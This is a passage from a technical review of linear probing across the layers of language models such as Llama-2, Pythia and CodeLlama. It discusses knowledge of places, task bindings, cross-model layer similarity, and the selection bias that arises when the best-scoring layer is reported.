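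The results are compatible because the two methods measure different things. By layer 19 of Llama-2-7B, a linear formula can recover a town's latitude from the hidden state at the end of its name. The hidden state at the end of a question predicts the answer only in layers near the top. The question test therefore does not support the claim that lower layers "lack" real-world knowledge, at least for the middle of the network.

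Facts were also unusual among their tasks. For arithmetic, the best layer was usually slightly before the last; in the 7B model, for example, layers 28 and 29 did better than layer 32. On maths problems whose correct answers they translated into other languages, accuracy fell with depth, though much less in the upper layers of the 70B model. The best layer therefore depends on the task, even with one method and one model.

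Chen and colleagues also found that the first 15 or so layers perform almost identically at all three sizes. This is little evidence about facts, because the fact scores in those layers are low at every size. But it raises the question of whether layer 15 of a small model corresponds to layer 15 of a large one or to a layer the same fraction of the way through.

### Absolute and relative depth

A deeper model might spread each stage of the process over more layers, or it might complete the early stages in as many layers as a small model does and use the rest for additional work. Curves for small and large models should line up when plotted against relative depth in the first case, and against layer number in the second.

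Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model and saved the hidden state of each text's last token at every layer. For each text and layer, they listed the ten other texts with the most similar hidden states. They called two layers similar if their lists overlapped. Two random lists would share about 0.5% of their entries.

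Across all pairs of models, a layer's best match in the other model usually lay at about the same relative depth. For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten nearest neighbours, and layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six. Layers 10 and 30 of Llama shared none, so depth mattered more for this text than which company had trained the model.

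The match is only approximate. In their example, layer 10 of 32 is 31% of the way through the Llama model, while layer 20 of 42 is 48% of the way through the Gemma model. The match is weakest when the two models differ greatly in depth. Wolfram and Schein compared Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, with Mistral-7B, which has 32. The early layers matched almost one to one, but the many middle layers of the large model matched only a few in the small one. They describe this pattern as typical, with the first 15 to 20 layers generally matching one to one. They suggest it occurs because models of every size have to parse their input, while the middle layers do more abstract work that a small model can compress.

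Their significance test doesn't distinguish between stretching and adding. It found that, for every pair of models, layer pairs near the diagonal of the comparison chart are more similar than the rest. But they define "near the diagonal" as a band that widens with the difference in depth. For models with 80 and 32 layers, the band matches each layer of the small model with 49 layers of the large one, including the layer with the same number, so the test would succeed under either account. The evidence for relative depth comes from where the best matches fell.

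Their result also depends on the text. With strings of random characters, the diagonal pattern disappeared, and both early and late layers grouped strings by their last few characters. Two web texts may be neighbours at a given layer for a reason as shallow as both ending with a request to follow the author on Twitter. Finding similar neighbours at similar depths in two models therefore doesn't show that both compute a fact such as Ghent's location at similar depths.

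For places and dates, the two accounts imply different results for Llama-2-70B. If its first 15 to 20 layers do the same work as those of Llama-2-7B, and that work includes locating places, the 70B model should match the 7B model's score by about layer 19, less than a quarter of the way through. Any later rise would come from extra processing that the smaller model can't do. If the process instead stretches with depth, the 70B model should still be well below the 7B model's plateau at layer 19. Gurnee and Tegmark describe a rise that lasts half the network in every model, as stretching would produce. However, their description might also fit a curve that reaches 0.88 by layer 19 and rises slowly to 0.91 by layer 40. They have released their data and code, so comparing the models at equal layer numbers would be straightforward.

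The 70B model's small advantage on world places can't be attributed to its 48 extra layers alone, because the models also differ in width and training. Wu and Wei compared two equally wide Qwen2.5 models and found that the all-layer probe did better on the deeper one only when the probe had many labels.

### Bindings fade before the last layer

The choice of layer makes a large difference for bindings. Ravulapalli and Chadha compared the best and last layers of Pythia-1.4B at seven points in training. The gap in score grew from each point to the next and reached 0.317. At the end, the last-layer probe scored about 0.38, or 2.3 times the baseline of one in six. Adding the gap gives about 0.70 for the best layer, close to the scores of their middle-layer probes in the larger Pythia models. Scores therefore probably peak near the middle layer or across a broad range of layers.

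Places show no comparable drop. One likely reason is that a probe for places reads the end of a name, before the model has a question to answer, while a probe for bindings reads the last token of the prompt, where the model must immediately name a task. At that token, the last layers turn the hidden state into a prediction, and Pythia-1.4B's predictions are usually wrong. Its 32% accuracy on the steering passages is not far below the last-layer probe's 0.38. If the last layers mostly hold the model's own answer, a probe there will repeat many of the model's mistakes. The gap between the middle and last layers would then widen during training if the middle layers learned the pairings faster than the answers improved.

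Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that the gap doesn't prove that information disappears, and this explanation goes beyond what they tested. Results on the model's errors fit it, but they come from different set-ups. In one, a probe on a layer chosen in advance named the right task for 95% of the passages the model got wrong, while in another, a decoder trained on the final hidden state did so for 14%. The decoder had only 20 training examples per task and was tested on new wording, so the choice of layer probably explains only part of the difference.

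Comparing model sizes using only the last layer would make Pythia-1.4B look about half as good at bindings as it is. If the gap between the last layer and the best layer varies with model size, the comparison could also rank the models in the wrong order. Ravulapalli and Chadha report this gap only for the 1.4B model.

Tang and colleagues found no sign that CodeLlama-13B applies successive operations on a box one by one across its layers. If models did work this way, deeper ones could handle longer stories. The researchers trained probes at each layer for the box's current contents and for its contents before the most recent operations. If the layers applied the operations in order, probes for older contents should peak in earlier layers. Instead, those probes did best at around the same layers as probes for the current contents, but with lower accuracy, as one would expect if they were only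 detecting objects that the two sets of contents had in common.

Tang and colleagues traced the attention heads that matter most to the answer. At the last token, heads in the middle layers bring in the position of the right object in the passage. Heads in later layers then attend to that object and make the model more likely to name it. A probe for the object itself should therefore do best fairly late in the network, while a probe for its position could succeed earlier. By contrast, small models that other researchers trained on artificial state problems combine changes layer by layer. Tang and colleagues suspect the difference is that their own passages mention each object by name, so the model can look it up at the end.

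### The cost of picking the best layer

A researcher who probes every layer and reports the highest test score will overstate the probe's accuracy, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually inflated by chance. Deeper models have more layers to choose from, so the bias grows with model size.

Suppose the test has 400 trials and a probe's true accuracy is *p*. The standard error of the measured accuracy is

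√(p(1 − p)/400)

which is 0.025 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.023 when *p* is 0.7. If all the layers were equally good and their errors independent, the best of *m* layers would exceed the true accuracy by the average maximum of *m* draws from a normal distribution. The last column of the table shows what happens if any two layers' errors have a correlation of 0.9, which multiplies the bias by √(1 − 0.9), or 0.32.

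| Layers | Average maximum, in standard errors | Bias, independent layers | Bias, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (as in Pythia-160M) | 1.63 | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| 32 (as in Llama-2-7B) | 2.07 | 0.052 | 0.016 |
| 80 (as in Llama-2-70B) | 2.43 | 0.061 | 0.019 |

The figures for independent layers are upper limits on the bias. Each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so neighbouring layers tend to get the same trials right and wrong. The bias is largest when many layers are about equally accurate. It also shrinks if a few layers are clearly better than the rest, since only nearly tied layers can come out best by chance.

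Most of the bias cancels when models of different sizes are compared. Even if the layers are independent, an 80-layer model gains only 0.02 more from it than a 12-layer one. This difference is much smaller than the jump in binding accuracy between Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. The bias also can't explain the 0.317 gap between the best and last layers of Pythia-1.4B. It would matter for the differences among the larger Pythia models, whose binding scores are all between 0.65 and 0.71.

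Picking the layer by its test accuracy matters most for a model that has learned nothing. With a true accuracy of one in six, the standard error over 400 trials is 0.019, and the best of 24 independent layers would average about 0.20 instead of 0.167. A reader could mistake that for early evidence of binding in a small model. For this reason, Ravulapalli and Chadha left out of their evidence an older set of Pythia results in which they had picked the layer this way.

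Choosing the best layer on the test set inflates R² only slightly for places, because there are many test items. With an R² of 0.75 on 7,900 places, picking the best of 32 independent layers would overstate R² by about 0.01. The overstatement would be about the same for Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers and an R² of 0.553. Even if Godey and colleagues did choose layers this way, their trend with size would remain. With only 45 test places, an R² of 0.6 would have a standard error of about 0.09, and picking the best of 32 independent layers could add nearly 0.2.

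A validation split removes the bias. Barenholtz set aside a fifth of the training names, fitted a probe at each saved layer on the rest, and kept the layer that scored best on that fifth. He then refitted that layer's probe on all the training names and scored it once on the test names. The winning layer's validation score is still biased upward, but its test score isn't, because the test names weren't used to choose the layer.

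The validation names must be as different from the training names as the test names are meant to be. When Barenholtz held out whole continents, he fixed layer 19 in advance instead of using the layer he had already chosen, because he had chosen that layer using names from every continent.

Fixing a relative depth in advance also avoids the bias, and it requires no labels for choosing the layer. This works for places, where 60% depth lies on the plateau at every size. It is riskier for bindings, because using the middle layer may have understated what Pythia-1.4B could do.
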